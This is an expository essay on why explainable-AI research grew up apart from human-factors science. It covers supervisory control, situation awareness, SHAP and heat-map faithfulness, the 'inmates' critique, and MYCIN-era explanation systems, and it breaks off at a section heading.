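# Why explainable AI research developed largely apart from human-factors science

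## What explainable AI and human-factors science each study

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that make the outputs or workings of an AI system understandable to people. Such work goes back to the 1970s, but the name now mostly refers to a wave of research that began around 2015. By then deep neural networks, programs that learn their behavior from examples and store it in millions of numerical weights, had become more accurate than older software at recognizing images and translating text, but nobody could tell from the weights why a network produced a particular output.

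Human-factors science is the study of people working with machines. It developed after the Second World War with a focus on people who controlled complex equipment. Broadly defined, it also includes cognitive engineering, which is the design of work and machines around how people perceive, decide and coordinate in a real job, and research on operators who supervise automated systems.

Explainable AI and human-factors science both concern people who have to make sense of machines, but a common complaint is that the two fields did not develop together.

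One case is enough to show what each would look at. An operator supervises a drone that carries supplies to field units in the mountains. No programmer wrote rules for when the drone should climb or which valley it should take. Engineers trained a neural network on simulated flights until it delivered reliably. Ten minutes from the drop point the drone leaves its planned line and swings west around a ridge. The operator can let it go on or take over. (The case is close to a real project. Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli (2021), in *Explaining autonomous drones*, described COGLE, a system that explained the flights of AI-controlled supply drones to people who had to pick the better of two drones for a mission.)

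A human-factors researcher would start by asking whether the operator notices the turn. She might miss it because she has watched an uneventful flight for forty minutes or has four other drones on the same screen. The researcher would also ask whether she can tell if the drone is avoiding something or has lost its way, and whether she can predict where it will go next. Another question is whether she will take over in time if the turn is a mistake and leave the drone alone if it is not.

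An explainable-AI researcher would start with the network and try to find out what in the camera image, the wind reading or the terrain map pushed its output toward a westward turn. The researcher would ask whether the drone would have flown straight on in a lighter wind, and whether the explanation matches the network's calculation or only sounds reasonable.

### Supervising a machine

Human-factors researchers call the operator's job supervisory control. The operator sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and steps in when needed. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, developed the idea from the 1960s on, by analogy with a manager whose staff turn general directions into detailed action and report back in summary. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, gave a strict and a broad definition. In the strict sense, which fits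 the supply drone, the computer acts through its own motors and adjusts to what its own sensors register, with only occasional correction from the person. In the broad sense, the computer need only condense data into a summary display or expand a short command into detailed actions, even if it gets no immediate feedback.

Sheridan and Hennessy also divided the supervisor's work into a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result to plan better. An explanation could help at any of these points, but each would need a different one. The supervisor has seconds to read an explanation while the drone is rounding the ridge, but may have an afternoon after it lands.

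During the flight, she needs situation awareness, which the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels in her 1995 theory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) summarized them as perceiving the basic elements, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting the near future. Our operator perceives a heading change and a falling battery, comprehends that the detour is using more power than planned, and projects that the drone may not get home.

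A mental model is more lasting. It is the person's internal picture of how the system works, which she uses to predict what it will do. If she believes that the drone always takes the shortest safe route, she will read the turn as a sign of danger ahead. But if the network has actually learned to avoid snow because of a quirk in the simulator, her mental model is wrong and she will misread the situation. In the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee advising the US military warned that people will struggle to keep an accurate mental model of a learning system whose behavior keeps changing.

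Observability is the matching property of the machine, the degree to which the person working with it can understand its current state, what it is doing and what it will do next. The term comes from cognitive engineering, where David Woods and Erik Hollnagel made it a basic requirement for automated systems. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) paired it with directability, the user's ability to redirect the machine smoothly when she sees a need. A drone operator needs both, because observability alone would let her see a problem but not correct it.

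The related term "transparency" causes much confusion because the two fields use it differently. Machine-learning researchers often call a model transparent when it is simple enough for a person to inspect. In human factors, transparency means a continuous display of what an automated system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Chen and colleagues based their three-level model of transparency on Endsley's levels. In slides for the National Academies, Jessie Chen phrased the levels as questions: what is the agent trying to achieve, why is it doing that, and what should the operator expect to happen? A drone whose neural network no one can interpret could still have a display that answers the first and third questions well. The two fields overlap on the second question, why the agent is acting as it is.

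The aim is appropriate reliance, which means using a system's output when it is right and setting it aside when it is wrong. In the standard reference, a 2004 review, John Lee and Katrina See called the attitude behind it calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the system's actual reliability. Chen and colleagues classified the possible outcomes. Accepting a sound turn by the drone is proper use, and overriding one is disuse. Accepting a bad turn is misuse. Overriding a bad turn is proper disuse if the operator's correction is good and an error if it is also bad. Designers find it uncomfortable that a good display will sometimes lower trust by showing the operator that the machine is unreliable. Chen and colleagues noted this effect, and Sheridan and Hennessy had already cautioned in 1984 that greater transparency need not produce greater trust.

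Human-factors researchers knew a lot about monitoring automated machines long before 2015. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, including watching for rare failures. Yet experiments from around 1950 had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The operator's emergency skills also fade, because the machine does the daily work. And because the computer was installed to do the job better than the operator can, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". She concluded that where the operator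 must follow the details, the computer has to decide by methods and criteria, and at a rate, that the operator can follow, even if that makes it somewhat less technically efficient. Bainbridge was thinking of computers that follow rules written by engineers, and checking can only get harder with a network whose rules nobody wrote. Specialists have kept returning to the paper. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, looked for the same ironies in three present-day domains, and Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, applied the idea to their own profession's remedies.

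### Explaining a model

Most explainable-AI research since 2015 has gone into post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains a model's output after the model has produced it. For example, a drone's network computes "turn west", and a second program then generates a reason. An explanation that reaches the drone's operator before she decides whether to intervene is a very different tool from one she reads the next day, though both are post-hoc. A National Academies committee made a related distinction between display transparency, which supports awareness in real time, and explainability, which looks backward at the reasoning behind an action. The committee thought that operators under time pressure would rely mainly on the display, and that explanations would mostly improve their mental models for later.

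The best-known kind of post-hoc explanation is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to an output. For images the scores often appear as a heat map laid over the picture. One widely used method, SHAP, borrows its arithmetic from game theory, where the problem is how to divide a team's winnings fairly among the players. It splits a model's output f(x) into a baseline and one score per input:

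f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

The baseline φ₀ is the model's average output. Each φᵢ is the change in the output when input i is added, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added. If the network's score for turning west averages 0.2 and is now 0.9, SHAP might attribute 0.6 to the ridge in the camera image, 0.2 to the wind, and −0.1 to the low battery, which together with the baseline add up to 0.9. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (2022) covers a project that applied SHAP to a drone's image-processing network and judged it successful at describing the drone's actions, in simulation and in real flight.

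Whether such scores are true to the model is the question of faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, whether or not people find it convincing. A simple check is to blank out the ridge in the image and run the network again. If the score for turning west hardly moves, the ridge was not doing the work that the attribution gave it. (The check has its own weakness, since an image with a hole in it may be unlike anything in the network's training, and the output may shift for that reason alone.)

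An explanation can be faithful or useful without being both. A perfectly faithful table of forty scores does not help someone who has five seconds to act. A fluent sentence about avoiding the ridge may help them a great deal on this flight but mislead them on the next if the network was responding to snow.

### Who does the work, and what counts as success

Explainable AI researchers are mostly computer scientists with a background in machine learning, and they publish at that field's conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML. In much of their work, they judge a method by whether it is faithful, runs fast, applies to many kinds of model, and preserves the model's accuracy. The intended audience for explanations has been debated from early on. In 2016 the US defense research agency DARPA launched a program on explainable AI, and participants later stressed in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and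 Bad Mental Models* (2021) that the program was meant to produce explanations that a system's users, and not only its developers, could understand.

Human-factors researchers are a more mixed group of psychologists and engineers, many of them working for armed forces, aviation bodies or the power industry. The 1983 workshop behind Sheridan and Hennessy's report included experts from university engineering departments, NASA, the Danish laboratory at Risø and Westinghouse. Researchers in the field publish in journals such as *Human Factors* and *Theoretical Issues in Ergonomics Science*, and they measure the person, or the person and machine together. DST Group, the Australian defense department's research arm, reviewed experiments on transparent autonomous systems and listed what they measured: operator performance, response time, situation awareness, perceived usability and workload.

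An experiment by Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, illustrates the human-factors approach. Participants acted as the operator of several unmanned vehicles and received suggestions from a software agent. Some displays showed only the agent's basic plan, others added its reasoning, and the fullest also showed its uncertainty. According to the National Academies committee, adding the reasoning raised correct use of the agent by 11% and correct rejection of its bad advice by 12%. Adding uncertainty raised correct use by only 2% but correct rejection by a further 14%. These results do not depend on how faithfully the display reflected the agent's internal computation, which an explainable-AI researcher would want to know first.

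Woods had described the underlying disagreement to AI researchers in 1985 in *Cognitive Technologies*, a paper in their field's own magazine. Woods argued that the AI programs of the day were designed as if the machine were the whole system, and were considered effective if their answers were usually correct. Woods proposed treating the person and the machine as one system, and considering it effective if the two together did better than either could alone. By that standard, a drone that usually flies well is part of a poor system if its operator cannot tell when it is flying badly.

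The fields overlap, though. The team on COGLE, an explainable-AI project, tested whether explanations taught people to predict which drone would do better. Explanations given after the decision had a small effect, and Stefik and colleagues came to think it would be better to give them beforehand.

### Three bodies of work about people

Research on people rather than algorithms includes at least three literatures, and researchers in each would have given the drone's designers different advice. People who argue about what explainable AI ignored tend to lump these literatures together.

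Human factors, which includes cognitive engineering, comes from work where mistakes can kill people. It has the most to offer on attention, workload, taking over from automation, and reliance over long hours. Marc Steinberg of the US Office of Naval Research described its limits at a 2019 National Academies panel on explainable AI and human-machine teaming. He said its use of AI has often been conservative and specific to one domain because its applications demand high reliability.

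Human-computer interaction, or HCI, studies how people use all kinds of interactive computing, and its researchers design and test new interfaces. Steinberg credited it with exploring many inventive methods and devices, but thought it covered too narrow a part of human factors for systems that make consequential decisions. An HCI researcher might ask whether the drone's explanation should come as a chart or as a conversation. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares the two in tools that warn drone operators of network attacks. It also examines operators' trust and reliance, so an HCI-style comparison can cover human-factors topics.

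The psychology of explanation studies what people want from an explanation and how it affects their understanding. Much of this research concerns learners and everyday reasoning rather than operators. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for the DARPA program, reports that people prefer causal accounts to correlations, that they often ask why one thing happened rather than another, that their goals affect which explanations they find good, and that they overestimate how well they understand complicated things. Because of this overestimation, asking an operator whether she now understands the drone may be an unreliable way to evaluate an explanation.

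Even careful authors blur the borders between these fields. Mueller and colleagues gave human factors and the psychology of explanation separate headings, but under human factors they listed a 2018 paper by Ashraf Abdul and others whose title describes it as an HCI research agenda. The distinction matters because an explainable-AI paper may draw heavily on the psychology of explanation without mentioning supervisory control. Such a paper supports the claim that the field ignored human factors, but not the broader claim that it ignored the human sciences.

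### The timeline and the claim

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1970s | Sheridan and others develop supervisory control; builders of rule-based medical programs such as MYCIN give them the ability to explain their conclusions |
| 1983 | Bainbridge publishes *Ironies of Automation* |
| 1985 | Woods asks AI researchers to judge person and machine as one system |
| 1995 | Endsley publishes the three-level theory of situation awareness |
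| 2002 | Christoffersen and Woods call for observable and directable automation |
| 2004 | Lee and See publish their review of trust and appropriate reliance |
| 2014 | Chen and colleagues propose a model of transparency for software agents |
| 2016 | DARPA launches its explainable-AI program, which runs from 2017 to 2021 |
| 2019 | Human-factors and AI researchers discuss explanation at the National Academies panel |
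| 2022 | The National Academies committee treats real-time display and explanation as two parts of transparency |
| 2026 | Explainable-AI research on drone operators measures trust and reliance |

The claim that explainable AI developed largely apart from human-factors science means that the human-factors concepts in the drone example (supervisory control, situation awareness, observability and appropriate reliance) had little influence on which explanation methods AI researchers built after 2015 or how they judged them. "Largely" allows for exceptions such as Hoffman, Gary Klein and William Clancey, who wrote the 2019 review with Shane Mueller and worked inside the DARPA program. Evidence for or against the claim could come from citations, authorship and the design of user experiments.

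There are four proposed reasons for the separation, and more than one may be true. AI researchers may have built explanations mainly for themselves, to debug and improve their models, rather than for operators. They may have learned what users need from explanations in the era of expert systems, the rule-based programs of the 1970s to 1990s, and then dropped those lessons when the technology changed. Models learned from data may also have posed a new problem, finding out what the model computes in the first place, for which human factors had no tools. Finally, the two fields had separate journals, funders and career rewards, which may have given researchers in each field little reason to read the other's work.

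## The case that AI researchers built explanations for themselves

The simplest proposed reason is that AI researchers built explanations that suited people like themselves. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) made this argument in a short workshop paper, *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum*. Tim Miller is a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, and the three included themselves in the criticism, writing that "most of us" in AI research design explanatory agents "for ourselves" and not for the people who will use them.

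### The "inmates" argument

The phrase comes from Alan Cooper, a software designer who blamed the awkwardness of high-tech products on companies that let programmers decide how a product should behave. In the summary of a conference talk, *The Inmates are Running the Asylum*, Cooper (1999) compared this to building contractors telling the architects where to put the windows. In his book of the same title, Cooper (2004) jokingly described programmers as a separate species, *Homo logicus*, who give up simplicity to gain control and dwell on what is possible at the expense of what is probable. Even a programmer who tries to make a product easy to use will check it against himself, the user he knows best.

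Miller and colleagues applied the argument to explanations by starting with the person who receives one. The psychologist Denis Hilton had written in 1990 that the verb "to explain" involves three things: someone explains something to someone. A true explanation can therefore work for one recipient and fail for another. Suppose Mr. Jones opened the window because he was hot. That answer works for someone who expected him to leave the window shut, but not for someone who expected him to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well. Researchers on explanation call the expected alternative the foil, and most hold that every why-question has one, even if the speaker doesn't mention it.

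The argument also requires that experts on a model be unusual recipients of explanations. Someone who has trained a classifier knows its architecture and data and probably already suspects certain faults, so her foils are an engineer's. Her idea of a good reason may also differ from other people's. Miller's (2021) lecture slides, *Explainable AI*, illustrate this with a medical puzzle. A patient has gained weight, feels tired and is nauseous. Her doctor estimates an 80% chance that she has stopped exercising, 50% that she has mononucleosis, 50% that she has a stomach virus, and 15% that she is pregnant. Each of the first three causes accounts for one symptom, while pregnancy accounts for all of them. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20, which is higher than the 0.15 for pregnancy. A programmer who equates the best explanation with the most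 probable one would have the machine report three separate causes, but many people would settle on pregnancy. Miller and colleagues cited experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which people preferred simple explanations to likelier ones more than the odds justified.

The remaining claim is that, in practice, researchers rely on their own sense of a good explanation. Miller (2017) said this of most work in the field in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a long survey of the philosophy and psychology of explanation, and the workshop paper supported it with a quick scan of 23 papers. The workshop paper concluded that failure is likely "in many cases" if the people who understand a model best also decide what counts as a good explanation of it. It proposed starting from what psychologists and philosophers already know about how people explain things to each other, and testing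 the results on people.

The claim about experts is plausible, but it has the least support, and the argument depends heavily on it. Miller and colleagues did not run an experiment comparing how model experts and other people judge the same explanations, and Cooper based his description of programmers on his own observations.

### Hoffman's account from inside the DARPA program

Robert Hoffman, one of the cognitive engineers who worked in DARPA's explainable-AI program, had watched AI researchers start on the problem. At the 2019 National Academies panel, he said that many of them had at first tacitly assumed that "being an explanation" was a property of statements. On this view, the machine would produce the right statements and spoon-feed them to the user, who would understand them and then behave appropriately.

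If this premise were true, a researcher could tell whether something is an explanation by inspecting it, much as one can tell whether a proof is valid. The recipient would no longer be one of Hilton's three places, and nobody would need to find out what the recipient already believes or is trying to do. Hoffman recalled that researchers initially thought they could manage without user models, which are stored representations of what a particular user knows and wants.

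The same premise shaped the first plans for experiments. Researchers would recruit large numbers of people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, give an explanation to half of them and nothing to the other half, and show that the explanation helped. This design cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of having something extra to look at. Hoffman's own worry was about sample size. If 70% of people judge an image correctly without the explanation and 72% do with it, the difference is statistically significant by the usual standard with 5,000 people in each group (p is about 0.03). With 100 in each group, it could easily be due to chance. A researcher running the larger study could report that explanations work, although two extra correct answers in a hundred may not matter to the system's users. Hoffman also noticed that researchers avoided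 interviewing participants afterwards, on the grounds that interviews take a long time to analyze, so they missed the most direct way to learn how people had understood the explanation.

He also criticized researchers' vocabulary, which he called "terminology abuse". They said that heat maps show what a machine "pays attention to" and that networks "recognize" objects, and they used "interpretability" in a computational sense far from its psychological one. Such borrowed words can lead researchers to assume that people understand an explanation instead of testing whether they do. Once a researcher calls a pattern of scores "attention", for example, it seems natural that people will understand it as they understand a colleague's gaze.

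Hoffman was recalling what he had seen and did not say how many researchers held the premise. He added that they had moved on. By 2019 they were running smaller studies of particular effects, with proper control conditions and validated rating scales, and some had begun to treat explaining as a dialogue.

Two years later he co-authored *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021), which described the pattern in published work. A paper often begins by asserting what makes a good explanation, for instance that it should be simple, and ends with an algorithm that implements the assertion, perhaps by mapping a large network onto a smaller structure. It gives no evidence that the assertion was justified or that the finished system helps a user. If good means simple, a simple output is enough for the method to succeed by the paper's only standard. Mueller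 and colleagues gave no count of such papers, and since Hoffman's group wrote both accounts, the second is not independent confirmation of the first. They did not attribute the pattern to indifference, writing that many AI developers are "understandably" not well versed in human-centered design.

### One heat map, two users

A heat map for an image classifier shows how a developer's own experience could mislead her about what other people need. A neural network that reads chest X-rays might give one patient a score of 0.91 for a collapsed lung. A simple program can make a heat map for that score by blanking out one small square of the image at a time and coloring red the squares whose removal lowers the score a lot.

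The developer of the network looks at a few hundred such heat maps before release. In many of them the reddest patch is outside the lungs, in a corner of the film where technicians place a metal letter to mark the patient's left side. She suspects that the network has learned to tell which hospital took the picture, because one hospital in the training data had many patients with collapsed lungs. She crops the corners, retrains the network and looks again. The map was crude but very useful to her, because she knew how the program made it and could follow up the clue in the data. If the clue had been false, she would have lost an afternoon. *AutoSIGHT* (2025), a paper on measuring expertise from eye movements, describes checking whether a model relies on the expected features as a common use of heat maps.

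Now a doctor in an emergency department gets a score of 0.91 and a map with a red patch over the upper right lung, about where a collapse would show. She has one image, one map and a few minutes. The map shows where the score was sensitive, but not what the network responded to there. It doesn't show why the output was a collapsed lung rather than a fold of skin, which can look similar and is probably the alternative she has in mind. It also doesn't show how often the network is right about patients like this one, or whether it has been tested on her hospital's portable X-ray machine.

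Above all, the doctor does not know whether a wrong score of 0.91 would have come with an equally sensible map. The map can help her judge this output only if maps of right outputs tend to look different from maps of wrong ones. Suppose the network is wrong in 10% of such cases, and the red patch falls in a sensible place for 60% of its right outputs and 55% of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, a sensible map multiplies the odds of an error by 55/60, which lowers the chance of error from 10% to a little over 9%. The map will probably reassure her much more than that small drop justifies.

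Real heat maps may add little to a network's own confidence as a way to detect its errors. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026). They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital system and examined 303,768 decisions per network, there and at two other sites, in the United States and Vietnam. For each decision they computed how strongly the heat map concentrated on the relevant part of the chest, then tested whether adding this number to the network's confidence improved error detection. They measured detection by the area under the curve, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct decision (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Adding the heat-map number never raised the area by more than 0.011. For one network, the relation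 between concentration and errors even reversed between hospitals, so a detector tuned at the first hospital performed worse at another.

No doctor looked at a map in that study, and a trained viewer may notice something that a single number doesn't capture. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports a test with domain experts in which participants who saw heat maps in addition to other explanations reached 81.7% accuracy, against 75% for those without the maps. The p-value was 0.09 on a one-tailed test, so the result is at most a hint that the maps helped.

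*Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* (Hoffman, Miller and colleagues, 2023) lists the questions that typically make a person want an explanation. A heat map partly answers one of them, "How can I repair the tool or help it work better?", which is a developer's question. It is nearly worthless for "What can't it do?" and "What do I do if it gets it wrong?", which are the doctor's questions. A developer who has just found the metal letter has good reason to think that heat maps are informative, and she may not notice how much of the information she supplied herself.

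### How far the premises hold

Miller and colleagues made a more modest claim than their title suggests. They exempted some work from their criticism. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and his co-authors cited no social science in their 2016 paper on explaining classifiers, but they had run a series of experiments with people, and Miller and colleagues called the work remarkable. They also accepted tests without people as valid, especially for methods in early development, and thought purely computational problems deserved attention too. They admitted that an AI researcher cannot reasonably be expected to master several hundred articles written for another audience. In his 2021 slides, Miller addressed his colleagues as "fellow inmates" and asked social scientists, whom he called the "wardens", to help.

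Miller later put the criticism more sharply in a talk abstract in *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), a volume of workshop proceedings, calling most work in the field "ignorant of the social sciences". Martens, Shmueli and colleagues made a different criticism in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), writing that researchers' interests, not the needs of applications, arguably drive the field. A good user study will lead a researcher with mistaken intuitions to change course, but it may not sway one who is simply more interested in algorithms. The 2017 argument is about intuitions and includes no evidence about motives.

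Building explanations "for ourselves" can also be legitimate, because developers are sometimes the intended users. Miller's survey listed debugging machine-learning models among the uses of explanation, and Martens and colleagues included improving models among its five main purposes. A developer's intuitions are a reasonable place to start when designing a debugging tool. The criticism is convincing when a researcher tests a method on herself and her colleagues and then offers it to doctors or drone operators.

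AI researchers' intuition may be a poor guide even to what their peers need. Mueller and colleagues cited a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and others, which found that data scientists typically did not use interpretability tools as the designers had intended. If that is common, saying that researchers built explanations for themselves is a little too generous, since the tools did not reliably suit their technical peers either. The finding also strengthens the case for testing.

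Researchers now test more, but their choice of participants can still reflect the old habit of designing for themselves. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) had 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision rate heat maps of small stock images. They scored whether each map gave enough information and whether it made them trust the classification, on items adapted from a scale that Hoffman's group had designed. These participants closely resembled the researchers. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) instead recruited 200 people from 21 countries, without any selection, and asked them to guess which of two objects in a picture each heat map pointed to. These participants were not insiders, but they had no decision to make with the map, and nothing depended on whether the model was right. Such a study would therefore answer some critics but not others.

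### What the critics thought was missing

Miller thought the missing knowledge was about explanation itself. His survey dealt with "everyday" explanations of particular events, and it drew four main lessons from philosophy and psychology about how to make a better explanation. Two are that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, and that they prefer causes to statistics. Both resemble findings in the DARPA program's 2019 literature review. The other two are that people expect one or two causes selected from many, and that they explain things to each other socially, as in a conversation, with some idea of what the other person already believes.

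Cognitive engineers started from the user's job. William Clancey, who had built explanation programs for medical expert systems in the 1980s, cited workplace studies at the National Academies panel. He said these studies, done since the end of that decade, indicated that software helps when it is interactive and fits how its users already reason and work. He recommended that designers observe people at work and develop the tool with them, to learn what kind of explanation the job requires and therefore what kind of computation. Mica Endsley told the same panel that explanation methods tend to be incomplete, too slow for real-time use and often not centered on the user. Emilie Roth, the panel's chair, asked whether a system needs to be explainable to be useful. She cited planning tools whose algorithms were opaque but which showed users enough of the surrounding situation to judge a proposed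 plan themselves.

The two kinds of advice lead to different products for the doctor and her X-ray. A designer who followed Miller would replace the heat map with a contrastive explanation, such as "a collapsed lung and not a skin fold, because no lung markings are visible beyond this line". A designer who followed Clancey and Roth would first spend some weeks in the emergency department, and might learn that the doctor's real difficulty is deciding which of eleven waiting patients to see next, or that comparing the new X-ray with the same patient's X-ray from last month settles most doubts without any explanation from the network.

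They could also disagree about trust. Miller and colleagues suggested that simpler explanations, which people more readily understand and accept, may be more useful if the main goal is to establish trust. For the patient in Miller's puzzle, that could mean giving her the answer she prefers instead of the more likely one. Mueller and colleagues insisted that an explanation should raise trust only where trust is justified, and warned that whatever makes an explanation persuasive can also convince people to rely on a bad system. This is the human-factors idea of appropriate reliance. It is mostly absent from the literature on everyday explanation, where the listener seldom has to decide whether to override the speaker.

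The critics have since moved toward each other. Hoffman and Miller were co-authors of the 2023 paper with the list of users' questions, and there Hoffman and colleagues advised against developing an explanation system on a convenient stand-in task, with bird classification as their example. That was a pointed choice. According to *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), researchers developed and tested a large share of the explanation methods for computer vision on one collection of bird photographs. (For birdwatchers, identifying birds is the actual task, and that study collected the views of people who use a bird-identification app.)

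In the same year, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) gave up on the idea that a better explanation of a recommendation would be enough. He cited evidence that people often do not engage with explanations. Drawing on the work of Hoffman and of Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experts decide, he proposed that for some important decisions the machine should make no recommendation and instead offer evidence for and against whatever the person is considering. To show the appeal of this, he asked the audience at a talk to choose between a friend who announces the answer and one who criticizes your ideas, and all but three of more than 100 people chose the critic. This evidence fits poorly with his own "inmates" argument, because people at a talk on explainable AI are not a representative sample of decision makers. A study he cited in the same paper had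 also found that participants least liked the designs that best curbed overreliance. An experiment in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) later tested his proposal and found no improvement in decisions.

How much of the separation the "inmates" argument can explain depends partly on which critics are right about what the field didn't know. If it lacked Miller's four lessons, the gap lay between AI and the psychology of explanation, and a researcher could start to close it from her desk by reading the survey, changing her algorithm so that it answers "why this and not that?", and recruiting some participants. If it lacked knowledge of the user's job, she could do all of this and still build the wrong thing for the doctor. She would also need access to a hospital, time to watch, and the freedom to conclude that the doctor needs something other than an explanation.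 Few machine-learning projects have room for that, and researchers' reliance on their own intuitions doesn't explain why.

The two diagnoses also call for different evidence. Miller and colleagues named human factors among the fields that explainable AI neglected, yet their reference list is mostly work by philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers, with nothing on supervisory control, situation awareness or trust in automation. By 2023 Miller was citing Lee and See's review of trust. But an AI researcher who followed the 2017 paper's advice exactly would have read Hilton and Lombrozo, and could still have known nothing about Bainbridge or Woods.

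## The case that the lessons of expert systems were dropped

AI researchers had met many of these problems before. In the 1970s and 1980s they built expert systems that explained their own advice. They then learned where the explanations fell short and redesigned them. Clancey, Hoffman and Mueller argue that the researchers who returned to explanation after 2015 left most of this work unused and repeated its early mistakes. The neglect they allege is harder to excuse than the neglect Miller describes, because it concerns AI's own older literature, which a computer scientist can read without learning another discipline.

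### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN was a Stanford program that advised physicians on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which drugs to give. Its medical knowledge was a set of if-then rules that its builders had collected from experts. One rule was that an organism that is gram-negative (it does not keep the dye in a standard laboratory stain) and round is probably *Neisseria*, with a certainty of 0.8 out of 1. To identify an organism, MYCIN looked for rules that could establish its identity, then tried to determine whether their conditions were met, either from other rules or by asking the physician.

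Scott, Clancey and colleagues described in *Methods for Generating Explanations* how the program turned this search into explanations. As it ran, it recorded its goals in a tree. Each node held one goal, the questions and rules the program had tried for it, and the reason any rule had failed. A physician who typed WHY instead of answering a question moved up the tree to the goal behind the question. Typing HOW led down the tree to the grounds for a conclusion the program had already reached.

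In one consultation, MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and prints Rule 37 in English, separating what it has established from what it still needs. It has established that the organism is gram-negative and rod-shaped, and can live with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch it in hospital, there is evidence of strength 0.8 that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family that includes many gut bacteria. The physician types WHY again, and MYCIN goes up a level: it needs the category to find the organism's identity, using Rule 3. The physician then goes down a level by asking HOW it established the organism's oxygen requirements. MYCIN cites Rule 27, which gave 0.8 for an organism that can live either way and 0.2 for one that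 lives without oxygen. When the physician asks HOW it established the gram stain, MYCIN answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

Producing explanations in English took little extra work. Every rule in MYCIN combined functions from a library of 60, and each function had a template with blanks, so the program could translate even newly added rules. The explanations were also faithful in a way that few heat maps are, since MYCIN printed the rules it was actually using. It could even answer some questions about why it had not reached a conclusion, by looking up the rules that would have led there and reporting what had blocked them.

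### What the replay left out

The people who built MYCIN were among the first to criticize its explanations. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) described a rule for combining two antibiotics, carbenicillin and an aminoglycoside. The rule omits the reason for combining them, which is that the drugs strengthen each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections. A specialist would know that and a novice might not, but MYCIN gave both the same explanation.

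Mueller and colleagues discuss another rule in their 2019 review for DARPA: if a patient has an infection and lives in California's San Joaquin Valley, the infection may be fungal. A physician who asked why could see the rule, but not what the valley has to do with fungus. The rule checks for an infection before it checks for the valley because a diagnostician settles the general type of disease before looking for subtypes. Whoever wrote the rule expressed that strategy only through the order of the conditions, so no explanation could include it.

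Clancey, who had joined the project as a doctoral student, sorted the missing material into three kinds in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*. Support knowledge is the reason behind a rule, such as what the valley has to do with fungus. Strategic knowledge is the plan for reaching a diagnosis. Structural knowledge is how diseases and findings relate, such as which infections are types of others. Clancey argued that making all three explicit would make a system easier to modify and understand.

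His later program, NEOMYCIN, separated the procedure for diagnosis from the facts about types of disease and their causes, which MYCIN's rules had combined. The procedure was written as general rules that named no disease, for steps such as looking for alternative explanations or trying to support one hypothesis. A program designed this way could tell a student that it was asking about recent travel in order to widen the list of possible diseases, which MYCIN could not. But its rules were harder to turn into useful English than MYCIN's, because a rule about diseases in general means little to a reader until the program fills in the details of the case.

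William Swartout, another computer scientist, came to a similar view through programs that advised on the heart drug digitalis. Mueller and colleagues quote an answer from this line of programs to a physician who asks why the computer needs a calcium level. According to the answer, the program's goal is to begin therapy, one step is to check sensitivities, and it is now checking the sensitivity due to calcium. This is accurate but doesn't explain what calcium does to a patient on digitalis. Swartout's XPLAIN (1983) was one of the first programs to treat justifying a recommendation as a separate task, which it did using background knowledge. Its successor, the Explainable Expert System, produced both the advice and the explanation from one high-level description of the subject, so the reasons were still available when a user asked for them.

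By 1988 Swartout and Johanna Moore were calling the original error the "recap as explanation" myth. They wanted a program to plan an explanation around the user's goals, offer another version if the first failed, and remember what it had already said. MYCIN's builders had run into the same difficulty when they collected its bad answers and found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew.

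Some researchers stopped explaining an expert system's conclusions by replaying its reasoning. REX, a 1992 program by Wick and Thompson, instead constructed a separate argument for the conclusion that was easier to follow than the real reasoning. This was a post-hoc explanation in the modern sense and, like modern ones, it may not be faithful to how the system reached its conclusion.

### Into tutoring

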